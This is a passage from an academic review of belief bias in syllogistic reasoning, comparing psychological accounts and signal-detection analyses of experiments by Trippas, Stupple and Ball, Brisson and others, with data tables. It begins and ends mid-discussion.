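The evidence about sensitivity is less clear than the model fits suggest. For the separate groups, the simple formula gives a d' of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, and the traditional interaction was statistically significant. The finding that sensitivity does not differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions therefore depends on the fuller model, which Stephens and colleagues seem to have fitted to each group's pooled answers.

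Their argument about thresholds also has a gap, because it depends on readers adjusting their threshold to the arguments they are given. Every participant first worked through two valid and two invalid practice problems with letters in place of words, and read the same definition of validity. They could have set a threshold then and kept it. If so, participants in the separate groups too would find believable arguments stronger and accept them more often, without changing their threshold. The answers from students who saw both kinds of conclusion don't settle the question either, because a version of the model in which the arguments changed strength also fitted those answers adequately.

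Another way to measure the bias is to use a task that doesn't depend on a threshold for saying yes. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley showed people two syllogisms at once and asked which was valid. Because people had to choose one, a general readiness to say yes could not help them. If believable conclusions make arguments look stronger, people should still favour the believable syllogism when the other is unbelievable, whereas a change of threshold alone predicts no such preference. The first two experiments showed no belief bias, which favours the threshold explanation. However, Trippas's thesis describes its four forced-choice experiments as compatible with the older idea that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

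## Explanations of belief bias and their predictions for harder problems

Signal detection theory describes where readers set their threshold for accepting an argument and how well they tell valid from invalid arguments, but it does not explain how belief affects the judgement. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what people do between reading a syllogism and answering. Most of these accounts were designed to explain the belief-by-logic interaction, which may partly be an artefact of analysing responses as percentages. Their predictions about harder arguments are worth testing whether or not the interaction is real.

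The invalid but believable argument from the cigarette set is enough to compare the explanations: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises fit a situation in which expensive whisky is addictive, where the conclusion is true. They also fit the earlier counterexample, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes and the conclusion is false. A reader who thinks of the counterexample, and understands that it makes the argument invalid, will reject the argument.

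### Selective scrutiny

Evans and colleagues suggested in 1983 that people might look at the conclusion first, accept it if they believe it, and try to work out whether it follows from the premises only if they don't. On this account, someone who accepts the cigarette argument makes no logical mistake, because she never checks the logic. She accepts the conclusion because she knows that whisky is addictive and is not a cigarette.

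If readers accept every believable conclusion and evaluate only arguments with unbelievable ones, harder arguments should produce more random errors but not more belief bias, as Stupple and Ball (2008) point out in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*. Suppose that on easy problems, readers accept 90% of valid and 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, an average of 50%. The belief effect is 100 − 50 = 50 points. If the arguments become so hard that readers can only guess about the unbelievable conclusions, they accept 50% of both kinds. The belief effect is still 50 points, but the logic effect drops from 40 points to zero. This assumes that readers who are stuck guess evenly. If they tend to say no, the belief effect will grow.

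Evans and colleagues came to doubt selective scrutiny because of their own recordings. If people check the premises because they disbelieve the conclusion, those who start with the conclusion should stop there much less often when it is unbelievable. The share of recordings that mentioned only the conclusion was 43% for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones, a difference too small to produce the interaction. Under this account, validity should also have no effect on acceptance of believable conclusions, but it raised acceptance by 18 points.

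### Misinterpreted necessity

In their other suggestion, readers start from the premises and may find that the conclusion must be true, cannot be true, or might be true. If it only might be true, the logically correct answer is no. Readers who don't understand this treat the question as open and answer from belief. Someone who accepts the cigarette argument in this way may have reasoned quite well, since she sees that the premises leave the matter undecided and only then answers from what she knows about addictive things.

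Misunderstanding "necessary" would explain why belief matters so much for invalid arguments, since the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were all possible. It does not explain the 33-point belief effect on valid arguments, whose conclusions follow necessarily from the premises. In *Necessity, possibility and belief*, Evans, Handley and Harper (2001) asked people in some conditions to judge whether a conclusion was possible, rather than whether it was necessary. People still rejected unbelievable conclusions more often than neutral ones, which a misunderstanding of "necessary" can hardly explain.

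Ball and Quayle (1999), in *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, defend a revised version, which they call metacognitive uncertainty. On this account, people fall back on belief when an argument overloads their working memory and leaves them unsure of the logic. Ball and Quayle argue that invalid arguments overload working memory more often because they require the reader to keep several mental models in mind. With many valid arguments, the first model already supports the conclusion, and further models would not change that.

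The revised version clearly predicts that as arguments get harder, more of them, including valid ones, will end in uncertainty, so the belief effect should grow and the logic effect should shrink. The original version's prediction is less clear, because a complicated valid argument is left undecided only if the reader fails to finish it.

### Mental models

Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham proposed in 1989 that people's belief in a conclusion determines how long they search for models that might refute it. As Trippas describes the process, people first build one model of the premises and check the conclusion against it. They reject the conclusion if it is false in that model, and accept it without searching further if it is true and believable. They look for other models only if the conclusion is true in the first one but unbelievable. In the cigarette argument, a reader thinks of the whisky,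 sees that the conclusion holds and accepts it without looking for the next model, which would refute it.

When an argument has only one model, the reader doesn't need to look for others, so belief should make little difference. The effect should be larger for arguments with several models, because belief can influence whether the reader keeps looking. However, the account also implies that the effect could shrink again on very hard arguments. If readers who doubt a conclusion look for a model that refutes it and cannot find one, they will accept the unbelievable conclusion too.

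Trippas reports that Newstead and colleagues found no interaction on one-model arguments, but Gilinsky and Judd found one in 1994. Oakhill and her colleagues themselves found that belief affected acceptance of these arguments. To explain this, they added a filter that removes unbelievable conclusions after reasoning, which is hard to distinguish from a plain response bias. Trippas considers the biggest potential problem to be the finding that people typically build only one model, whatever the argument. If so, a decision about whether to look for a second model can't explain much.

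### Selective processing and the default-interventionist account

Evans, and independently Klauer and colleagues, kept the idea that people reason by building mental models but assumed that they build only one. In this account, known as selective processing, people by default accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. If they go on to think about the argument, they try to build a model in which a believable conclusion is true, or one in which an unbelievable conclusion is false.

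A reader can therefore accept the cigarette argument by default, without thinking further, or she can look for a situation that fits both the premises and the conclusion, find the one with the whisky, and take it as proof. If the conclusion had been unbelievable, she would have looked for a situation that refuted it and found one. No situation refutes a valid argument, so a reader who looks for one and fails will correctly accept the conclusion even though she doubts it.

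Selective processing is one of a family of default-interventionist accounts. These accounts distinguish intuitive processing, which is fast and needs little working memory, from deliberate processing, which is slower and needs more. Intuition produces an answer based on belief, and deliberation may or may not override it. In the simplest version, deliberation always gives the logical answer when it happens.

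The two versions lead to different acceptance rates. The table shows these rates if readers deliberate successfully on 80% of easier problems and 20% of hard ones, and give the default answer on the rest.

| | Belief effect | Logic effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective processing, 80% deliberation | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Selective processing, 20% deliberation | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Unbiased deliberation, 80% | 20 | 80 | 0 |
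| Unbiased deliberation, 20% | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Real readers are much less consistent than this, but the direction of the changes is informative. In both versions, the belief effect grows and the logic effect shrinks as problems get harder. Only the biased search produces an interaction, and that interaction shrinks too, because the default answer affects valid and invalid arguments equally. An experimenter who measured belief bias by the size of the interaction would conclude that difficulty had weakened the bias.

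The prediction assumes that difficulty reduces deliberation. A tight time limit very likely reduces it, but a complicated argument might instead make a reader notice that she is unsure and slow down. She might also deliberate, get lost and guess, and her errors would then be random, as under selective scrutiny.

### Parallel processing

The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed in 1996 that people have an associative system and a rule-based system that work on a problem at the same time, whereas in the accounts above that start with belief, logic comes later or not at all. If the two systems produce different answers, the reader has to resolve the conflict. With the cigarette argument, knowledge about whisky favours yes and the rule-based system favours no, and people often give the answer that fits their beliefs.

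Stupple and Ball note that a parallel account, in which readers work out a belief-based answer and a logical answer at the same time, must also assume that they wait for both before deciding. If readers gave whichever answer came first, and belief always came first, logic would never influence them. A later version assumes instead that the simpler process finishes first, whether that is belief or logic. Readers may then reach the logical answer to a very simple argument before considering whether its conclusion is true, and logic can interfere even when they are asked only whether the conclusion is believable.

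In both versions, harder arguments should increase the influence of belief, because complexity delays or prevents the logical answer. But in the later version, all that matters is how hard the argument is compared with judging whether its conclusion is true. If that judgement takes some thought, people may use logic to settle even a moderately hard argument before belief has much influence.

### Reading times, eye movements and reading order

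Acceptance rates alone do not distinguish these accounts well, because most predict a larger belief effect on harder arguments. The accounts differ more in where they predict people will spend their time. The predictions below are based mainly on Stupple and Ball, and those for mental models on Ball and Quayle.

| Account | Belief effect on harder arguments | What should take longer |
|---|---|---|
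| Selective scrutiny | About the same | Arguments with unbelievable conclusions |
| Misinterpreted necessity (revised) | Larger | Invalid arguments |
| Mental models | Larger once there are several models | Arguments with unbelievable conclusions |
| Selective processing | Larger | Unbelievable conclusions no longer than believable ones |
| Parallel processing | Larger | Conflict problems |

Thompson and colleagues found in 2003 that people spent more time on arguments with believable conclusions than on those with unbelievable ones. This is the reverse of what selective scrutiny and mental models predict. Thompson and colleagues proposed that people set themselves a deadline, and allow more time when they like the conclusion and would welcome support for it. Stupple and Ball are cautious about the result because the study recorded only the total time for each problem, which doesn't show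 whether people spent the extra time on the premises or the conclusion. They also criticize Thompson and colleagues for not checking whether a few very long times had distorted the analysis.

Ball and Quayle tracked the eye movements of 20 psychology students, 17 of whom gave usable recordings, and compared how long they looked at the premises before and after first seeing the conclusion. If doubt makes people look for further models, they should return to the premises for longer after an unbelievable conclusion, but the students did not. They looked at the premises of invalid arguments for longer after seeing the conclusion than before, while for valid arguments the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Ball and Quayle took this as support for metacognitive uncertainty.

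In 2006, Ball and colleagues published another eye-movement study that went against the mental models account. According to Trippas, people in this study did not spend the extra time on invalid arguments that metacognitive uncertainty predicts, and Ball and colleagues now favoured selective processing. In both studies, the valid arguments always began with a "some" premise and the invalid ones with a "no" premise, so premise order might explain any difference in time between them. Stupple and Ball corrected this flaw in 2008 and found that people looked longest at the premises of conflict problems, which is consistent with parallel processing.

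Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) argued in *When logic and belief collide* that response times and differences between people supported the selective processing account. People seem to be reliably slower on problems where logic and belief conflict. Purcell, Roberts and colleagues, in *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, cite evidence that people are slower and less confident on these problems even when they give the wrong answer. This is hard to explain by selective scrutiny, because people who accept a believable conclusion without checking it have no way of noticing a conflict.

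In the 1983 recordings, participants who began with the premises had shown less belief bias. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, therefore tried to change how people reason by putting either the premises or the conclusion first on the screen. They gave 80 students eight syllogisms each from the 1983 materials. For half of the students, the rest of the problem appeared three seconds later, to make them attend to the first part.

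| | Belief effect | Logic effect | Conclusions accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises first | 31 | 23 | 68% | 15.6 s |
| Conclusion first | 25 | 11 | 48% | 19.4 s |

Seeing the conclusion first made people slower, less willing to accept any conclusion and significantly worse at logic, but it did not make them more biased. The three-second delay affected neither the belief effect nor the logic effect. Lambell and colleagues suggest that people naturally reason from the premises to the conclusion, and that trying to fit a given conclusion into the first model makes it harder to build any model.

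This experiment therefore made the task harder without increasing the belief effect. Applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled answers supports this. When the conclusion came first, sensitivity was lower for both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and their thresholds were about 0.65 apart, compared with 0.94 when the premises came first. Lambell and colleagues wondered whether belief bias had already reached its maximum. This seems unlikely, because the effect was 25 to 31 points and the same materials had produced one of 47 points in 1983. However, with 40 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

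Whether people are given a conclusion at all matters more. *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports four experiments that tested this. People who judged a given conclusion showed belief bias, but the order of the terms in the premises did not sway them. People who had to produce a conclusion were swayed by the order of the terms but did not show belief bias. This suggests that people work backwards from a conclusion when they have one, as selective processing assumes, and forwards from the premises when they don't. But Oakhill and her colleagues had found belief bias when people produced their own conclusions, so a given conclusion may not be essential to the effect.

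### Whether it is reasonable to use belief

All of these accounts treat reliance on belief as a failing, and in the experiments it is, because it goes against the instructions. Outside the laboratory, people usually read an argument to find out whether its conclusion is true. Evans and colleagues noted that if a valid argument has a false conclusion, something must be wrong with its premises. The premises of the cigarette argument, for example, imply that some cigarettes are not addictive. Someone who is certain that all cigarettes are addictive should infer that one of the premises is false. She would be right not to believe the conclusion, but an experimenter would count her "no" as an error.

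The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reject classical logic as the standard for reasoning. They argue that people reason about probabilities, and that psychologists should judge arguments by whether they preserve probability. Roughly, the conclusion of a good argument cannot be more uncertain than its premises taken together. On this view, many supposed errors are habits that make sense in everyday life, where little is certain.

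Trippas makes two points that limit how well the probabilistic account explains belief bias. First, for most traditional syllogisms, almost the same arguments are acceptable by the probabilistic standard as by the logical one, so the cigarette argument is still a bad one. Second, in Oaksford and Chater's model, people avoid conclusions of the form "some ... are not ..." because they carry so little information, yet participants in the classic experiments judged such conclusions with some success.

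Keith Stanovich has continued to argue that errors from belief bias are real failures of rationality. He and Richard West found in 1997 that people with higher general intelligence resist belief bias better. If relying on belief were rational, one would expect intelligent people to do it more.

A better defence of using belief doesn't require a new standard of validity. Readers make mistakes when they assess arguments, so if valid arguments tend to have believable conclusions, readers should use believability as evidence about validity.

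### The ideal threshold for a reader who makes mistakes

Signal detection theory gives the right amount of reliance on belief. Let x be how strong an argument seems. As before, invalid arguments average 0 and valid ones average d', with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Let P be the probability that an argument with this kind of conclusion is valid, before the reader has assessed the argument itself. The log prior odds are

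L = ln[P / (1 − P)]

L is zero if P is 50%, positive if the argument is more likely to be valid than not, and negative if it is less likely.

The impression x is evidence for validity to the extent that valid arguments produce it more often than invalid ones. For two bell curves, the logarithm of that ratio is

−(x − d')²/2 + x²/2 = d'x − d'²/2

By Bayes' rule, adding L gives the log odds that the argument is valid once the reader has assessed it. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, she should accept whenever L + d'x − d'²/2 is above zero. The ideal threshold is the point at which it equals zero:

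x = d'/2 − L/d'

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves, where a reader with no useful beliefs should put her threshold. The second term adjusts the threshold for belief, and because it has d' in the denominator, the adjustment gets larger as the reader gets worse at telling valid from invalid arguments.

Suppose 60% of arguments with believable conclusions and 40% of those with unbelievable conclusions are valid. Then L is 0.41 for believable conclusions and −0.41 for unbelievable ones.

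| d' | Threshold, believable | Threshold, unbelievable | Gap | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 0.27 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 28 |
| 0.5 | −0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 57 |

An ideal reader hardly uses belief when problems are easy and relies on it heavily when they are hard. If people behave like the ideal reader, the gap between their thresholds should grow as problems get harder. A growing belief effect is not enough to show this, because the earlier example produced one with a constant gap.

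The formula also weakens the argument from intelligence. People who are better at logic have a higher d', so they should rely less on belief even if everyone uses it sensibly.

However, all of this depends on believability predicting validity. In the experiments it doesn't, because researchers make half of the arguments valid for believable conclusions and half valid for unbelievable ones. L is then zero, and the ideal threshold is d'/2 for both. For the reader in the bottom row of the table, using belief raises accuracy from about 60% to 63% where the 60% and 40% figures hold. If she uses the same thresholds in a belief-bias experiment, her accuracy falls to 57%.

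Believability plausibly predicts validity to some extent in everyday life. A valid argument from true premises always has a true conclusion, while an invalid one may not, so if people mostly argue from true premises, a false conclusion is a sign of bad logic. The strength of this relationship is uncertain. The pooled 1983 thresholds are about right for a reader who expects 65% of arguments with believable conclusions to be valid, and 31% of those with unbelievable ones. Those expectations aren't absurd, but they come from averages over many people and don't show how any participant arrived at her answers.

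To behave like the ideal reader, people would also have to know roughly how well they can judge each argument and adjust their thresholds to match. When easy and hard problems come in random order, they would have to move both thresholds from one problem to the next, and people often fail to make such shifts in memory experiments.

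## Experiments with harder arguments

Most accounts of belief bias predict a larger belief effect on harder arguments, but a constant gap between the thresholds for accepting believable and unbelievable conclusions would also produce one. Distinguishing between these explanations therefore requires measuring accuracy and thresholds as well as the size of the belief effect.

Most researchers have made arguments harder by changing their form. One group changed only the content.

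### One situation or several

Most of these experiments compare syllogisms that need one mental model with syllogisms that need several. For example, if all robins are velps and all velps are birds, one model is enough to show that all robins are birds, regardless of what "velp" means.

The cigarette premises from 1983, that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, are consistent with at least three situations. In all of them, some inexpensive cigarettes are not addictive.

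| Situation that fits the premises | "Some cigarettes are not addictive" | "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are addictive, but whisky is | True | True |
| Expensive cigarettes are addictive, and so is whisky | True | True |
| Expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things | True | False |

Only the conclusion about cigarettes holds in every row. Readers who stop after either of the first two situations will accept both conclusions, and will be right about cigarettes only by luck.

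Invalid conclusions also tend to be more obviously wrong when a syllogism has only one model. For example, if some lorries are velps and all velps are vegetables, then some lorries must be vegetables, which contradicts the conclusion that no lorries are vegetables. Psychologists call this kind of problem determinate because the premises settle whether the conclusion is true or false. The invalid cigarette problem is indeterminate because its premises leave open whether the conclusion is true. Experiments that compare simple and complex syllogisms therefore often change both the number of situations to consider and whether the invalid conclusions are impossible or merely unproven.

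Newstead and colleagues reported five experiments in 1992. The first two used only determinate syllogisms, and the belief-by-logic interaction disappeared. Misinterpreted necessity predicts this result, because people who misunderstand "necessary" go wrong only when a conclusion is possible but unproven. Selective scrutiny predicts that the interaction would remain. A version of the mental models account could also explain the result, so the third experiment compared that account with misinterpreted necessity. The results favoured mental models, as did those of two follow-up experiments. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people who find a believable conclusion true in their first mental model do not build another.

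In these experiments, the interaction depended on the form of the argument, but the interaction is also the measure most open to doubt. If people answer nearly all of the simple problems correctly, their acceptance rates are close to 0% and 100%, which leaves little room for an interaction to appear. Trippas says the same experiments show that simpler syllogisms also weaken the general preference for believable conclusions, but he questions both findings because they did not come from a signal detection analysis.

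Evans and Pollard got a different result in 1990. According to Stupple and Ball, more complex problems made people worse at telling valid from invalid conclusions but did not increase the belief effect. Selective scrutiny predicts that complexity will add random errors in this way. But Klauer, Musch and Naumer objected that answers to the complex problems varied less, so the same belief effect was larger relative to that variation.

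A threshold analysis leads to the opposite conclusion. If the belief effect stayed the same while sensitivity fell, the thresholds for believable and unbelievable conclusions probably moved closer together. The same result can therefore show belief's influence growing, staying constant or shrinking, depending on the measure a researcher chooses.

### A change in the order of the terms

Stupple and Ball's 2008 experiment on inspection times provided a better test of complexity. They gave 48 undergraduates 16 syllogisms each, half in an easy figure and half in a figure that earlier studies had found harder.

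In the easy figure, the middle term ends the first premise and begins the second, as in "some artists are ballerinas, and no ballerinas are cooks." In the harder figure, it begins the first premise and ends the second, as in "some ballerinas are artists, and no cooks are ballerinas," so the reader has to rearrange the premises mentally to bring the two mentions together. The harder version differs only in its more awkward wording. Swapping the terms within either premise doesn't change its meaning, so the two versions are logically identical and have the same number of models.

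The table gives the acceptance rates in percent. The last three columns are calculated from the others.

| Figure | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect | Logic effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76 | 72 | 71 | 36 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 31 |
| Harder | 88 | 60 | 61 | 25 | 32 | 31 | 8 |

The belief effect was significantly larger in the harder figure (p = .017). Most of the increase came from unbelievable conclusions, which people accepted 54% of the time in the easy figure and about 42% in the harder one. The interaction nearly vanished in the harder figure, because belief affected judgements of valid arguments almost as much as judgements of invalid ones. In the experiments by Newstead and colleagues, it was simple problems that removed the interaction.

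Stupple and Ball point out that most theories would predict this if difficulty makes people fall back on belief more often. But judging by their answers, participants did not find the harder figure harder. They were right about 60% of the time in the easy figure and 66% in the harder one. Every theory Stupple and Ball consider predicts a smaller logic effect on harder problems, but the effect here was larger, though not significantly.

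Stupple and Ball acknowledge that this may cast doubt on their manipulation. They suggest that people were generally more reluctant to accept conclusions in the harder figure, which hid the loss of logical accuracy. Signal detection analysis gives this little support. General reluctance would have raised the thresholds without changing sensitivity (d'). In the pooled data, d' for believable conclusions was 0.15 in the easy figure and 0.90 in the harder one, while for unbelievable conclusions it was about the same in both (0.94 and 0.93).

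The timings are better evidence of difficulty. Participants had to click on a masked premise or conclusion to read it, and the computer recorded how long they kept each one open. They spent longer on the conclusions of problems in the harder figure (p = .039) but no longer on the premises, which is odd because the premises are what the reader has to rearrange. The experiment shows an increase in the belief effect, but it is less clear that difficulty caused it.

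### Simple and complex syllogisms with confidence ratings

In their 2013 paper on the signal detection model, Trippas and colleagues compared simple and complex syllogisms and collected confidence ratings. They found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. Trippas's thesis seems to contain both of the paper's experiments in full.

In the first experiment, 91 psychology students each judged 64 syllogisms. The students were randomly assigned to see either only simple syllogisms with one model (47 students) or only complex ones with several (44 students). Each student judged twice as many arguments as participants in the 2010 experiments by Dube, Rotello and Heit, whose case depended on finding no difference in accuracy. A computer randomly assigned content to argument forms for each student, so an unlucky match of content and form could not affect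 the whole sample. The middle terms were nonsense words, which kept the premises from being obviously true or false.

Trippas measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, A<sub>z</sub>. This is the probability that a randomly chosen valid argument gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 indicates guessing and 1 indicates perfect accuracy. The threshold gap is the difference between his threshold estimates for unbelievable and believable conclusions.

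| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable accepted | 91% | 78% |
| Valid, unbelievable accepted | 87% | 75% |
| Invalid, believable accepted | 11% | 60% |
| Invalid, unbelievable accepted | 6% | 41% |
| Belief effect | 4.5 | 11 |
| Logic effect | 80.5 | 26 |
| Interaction | 1 | 16 |
| A<sub>z</sub>, believable | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| A<sub>z</sub>, unbelievable | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Threshold gap | 0.19 | 0.28 |

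The complex syllogisms were clearly harder, since the logic effect fell by more than two thirds. Yet students spent only about a second and a half longer on each one, roughly 12 seconds instead of 10, so the difficulty did not prompt much extra thought.

All three measures of belief's influence were larger for complex syllogisms than for simple ones, but the evidence for these increases is very uneven. Accuracy differed significantly between believable and unbelievable conclusions for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones, and the contrast between the groups was also significant (p = .021). The threshold gap did not differ reliably between the groups (p = .54). The belief effect rose from 4.5 to 11 points, but Trippas does not list this increase among his significant results.

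Selective scrutiny fits these results poorly because it predicts better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions for both simple and complex syllogisms. Misinterpreted necessity, mental models and selective processing all predict a difference in accuracy only for complex syllogisms.

But the difference would have been harder to detect with simple syllogisms. An increase in A<sub>z</sub> from 0.64 to 0.70 is an increase in sensitivity of a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The same increase in sensitivity would raise an A<sub>z</sub> of 0.89 only to about 0.92, which could easily go undetected in a group of 47. The conclusions also used "no" or "some" on simple problems, but always "some ... not" on complex ones. "No vehicles are lorries" is arguably more blatantly false than "some lorries are not vehicles", so the wording should, if anything, have made belief more influential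 on the simple problems.

A bigger worry is that the accuracy effect on complex syllogisms may not be real. Trippas later gave problems of the same kind to three more groups, with standard instructions and no time limit. In the table, the values for Experiment 8 are averages over students of higher and lower ability, weighted by group size.

| Experiment in the thesis | People | A<sub>z</sub>, believable | A<sub>z</sub>, unbelievable | Threshold gap | Belief effect |
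|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (complex group) | 44 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 11 |
| 6 (no time limit) | 44 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 12 |
| 7 (standard instructions) | 32 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 21.5 |
| 8 (no time limit) | 49 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 12 |

Averaged over all 169 people, the difference in accuracy was almost exactly zero. This agrees with the meta-analysis of 22 data sets, which found practically no difference in sensitivity for the average reader. The belief effect ranged from 11 to 21.5 points in groups that did essentially the same task, a wider spread than the difference between simple and complex syllogisms. So we would learn very little by comparing the belief effect in one study of easy problems with that in another study of hard ones.

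One of Trippas's forced-choice experiments gives the accuracy effect some support. People could see the premises of only one argument in each pair at a time. They were right 77% of the time when both conclusions were unbelievable and 72% when both were believable. The difference was only just significant (p = .048), and he had found no similar effect in his earlier experiments, which showed both sets of premises together.

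Trippas suspected that the results were inconsistent because people differ. In Experiment 7, people who took longer per problem tended to reason better about unbelievable conclusions (r = .32). Among the slowest quarter, A<sub>z</sub> was 0.10 higher for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones. Among the fastest quarter, it was 0.15 lower, though this difference was not quite significant. He found this pattern by exploring the data after finding nothing in the planned analysis, so it needed a separate test.

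### Complex syllogisms, time limits and ability

Experiment 8, which appears to be the second experiment in the 2013 paper, tested this. All 85 students got complex syllogisms. Some had ten seconds per problem and the others had no time limit. Trippas also gave everyone a ten-minute intelligence test with verbal and numerical questions, and split them into two groups at the median score.

| Group | People | A<sub>z</sub>, believable | A<sub>z</sub>, unbelievable | Threshold gap | Belief effect |
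|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ability, no limit | 23 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 17.5 |
| Higher ability, ten seconds | 18 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 16.5 |
| Lower ability, no limit | 26 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Lower ability, ten seconds | 18 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 13.5 |

In this experiment, time pressure reversed the effect of believability on accuracy among higher-ability students. With no time limit they reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions (p = .022), but with ten seconds they reasoned better about believable ones (p = .026). Trippas and colleagues report in their summary that the effect disappeared under time pressure and in people of low cognitive capacity. That is a fair description of the lower-ability students, but it understates the change in the higher-ability students.

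Trippas's explanation draws on mental models and selective processing. Able students need time to look for a situation that refutes a conclusion they doubt, and a time limit cuts the search short. But they can usually find a situation that supports a believable conclusion before time runs out. This would explain why the time limit reduced their accuracy so much on unbelievable conclusions and not at all on believable ones.

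The explanation is attractive, but the groups were small, with as few as 18 people. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Showing that the effect depends on ability requires a significant three-way interaction between believability, time limit and ability, and that interaction was only marginal (p = .076).

The thresholds are more informative about whether belief bias depends on difficulty. The time limit clearly made the task harder, reducing the logic effect from about 28 points to 10. But the belief effect did not reliably increase, and neither the time limit nor ability reliably changed the size of the threshold gap. Lower-ability students without a time limit had the smallest belief effect of any group. So people who reasoned much less accurately were not measurably more inclined to prefer believable conclusions.

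Difficulty can also come from the way an argument appears on the page. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) made the problems harder to read and expected this not to harm reasoning. Instead, people became less accurate, and the usual link between ability and the effect of belief on accuracy seemed to disappear. They also found that more able people shifted their thresholds less in response to belief, a pattern absent from the 2013 experiment.

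Complexity may also matter in the other direction. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2017) found in *When fast logic meets slow belief* that, on multiple-model syllogisms, belief interfered with judgements of validity more than validity interfered with judgements of belief.

### The same form with different content

Changing the form of an argument can change more than its difficulty. Readers may use a different strategy, the conclusion may need different wording, and the invalid conclusions may change from ones the premises rule out to ones the premises neither prove nor rule out. In *Belief bias is stronger when reasoning is more difficult*, Brisson, de Chantal and colleagues (2014) tried to avoid these problems by varying only the content of their arguments.

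Content can affect an argument's difficulty without changing its form, because people use what they know to think of counterexamples. For example, it is invalid to argue that all cars have engines, this machine has an engine, and so this machine is a car. Anyone who thinks of a lorry can see why. An argument of the same form is harder to reject when the reader cannot easily think of a counterexample. Revlin and colleagues proposed that familiar content can also stop people from reversing a premise.

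Brisson and colleagues gave 191 people problems at two levels of difficulty. Logic and belief supported the same answer in some problems and conflicted in others. Comparing performance on these two kinds of problem is another way to measure the belief effect. The effect was significantly larger on the difficult problems. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 73 people and a wider difference in difficulty, the effect increased more between the easier and harder problems.

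These experiments provide the most direct support for the idea that belief bias grows with difficulty. The increase appeared twice, the first sample was large for this literature, and the bias increased more when the difference in difficulty was larger. A strategy that people use only for certain argument forms cannot explain the increase.

A constant threshold gap can produce both findings, because the belief effect then grows more the further sensitivity falls. The findings therefore do not show that belief had a stronger influence on how people decided. Distinguishing a constant gap from a growing one requires estimates of sensitivity and thresholds at each level of difficulty.

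Varying the content can also change how strongly people believe the conclusion, and a more believable conclusion should produce a larger effect however hard the logic is. The quality of these experiments therefore depends on how closely the easy and difficult conclusions are matched for believability.

In their third study, Brisson and colleagues removed the classic belief-by-logic interaction by adjusting the difficulty of the problems. To see how this could work, suppose that readers accept believable conclusions whenever an argument seems stronger than −0.5, and unbelievable ones only when it seems stronger than 0.5. The valid arguments are fairly clear, with an average strength of 1.5, while the invalid ones are harder to recognise and average −0.5.

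| | Believable accepted | Unbelievable accepted | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (average 1.5) | 98% | 84% | 14 |
| Invalid, hard to recognise (average −0.5) | 50% | 16% | 34 |
| Invalid, easy to recognise (average −1.5) | 16% | 2% | 14 |

When the invalid arguments are hard to recognise as invalid, the interaction between belief and validity is about 20 points. It drops to zero if the experimenter replaces them with invalid arguments that are as clear as the valid ones, even though belief moves the threshold for accepting an argument by one unit in both cases.

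Belief may matter more for invalid arguments because they are usually harder to judge. This explanation of the interaction between belief and validity is simpler than most of the theories psychologists have proposed. It would also explain why the interaction vanished when Newstead and colleagues used only determinate syllogisms, whose invalid conclusions contradict the premises and should be easy to reject. It cannot explain everything, because valid arguments can also be hard, and in Stupple and Ball's harder figure the interaction shrank even though the invalid arguments did not become as easy to judge as the valid ones.

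Researchers still use these problems, though not always to study difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, uses 24 of them in modified form because the language model GPT-4 made mistakes on them. Its instructions tell people to answer no if a conclusion is possible but not certain, so they are unlikely to misunderstand what "follows" means.

### Ceilings and constant thresholds

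People who answer almost everything correctly cannot show a large belief effect. If half of the problems are conflict problems, the belief effect equals accuracy on the other half minus accuracy on the conflict problems. When people get at least half of the problems right, the effect is largest if every error falls on a conflict problem, which makes the error rate on those problems twice the overall error rate. The belief effect therefore cannot exceed twice the overall error rate.

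Students in Trippas's study made errors on about 10% of the simple syllogisms, which limited their belief effect to about 20 points. They made errors on 37% of the complex ones, which raised the limit to 74 points. The belief effect was larger on the complex syllogisms (11 points, compared with 4.5 on the simple ones), but it was a smaller share of the possible effect.

The next table compares these results with those of Stupple and Ball. The threshold gaps come from applying the simple signal detection formulas to the pooled acceptance rates, so they differ from Trippas's own estimates. An error is in the direction of belief if someone rejects a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion or accepts an invalid one with a believable conclusion.

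| | Correct answers | Belief effect | Threshold gap | Errors in the direction of belief |
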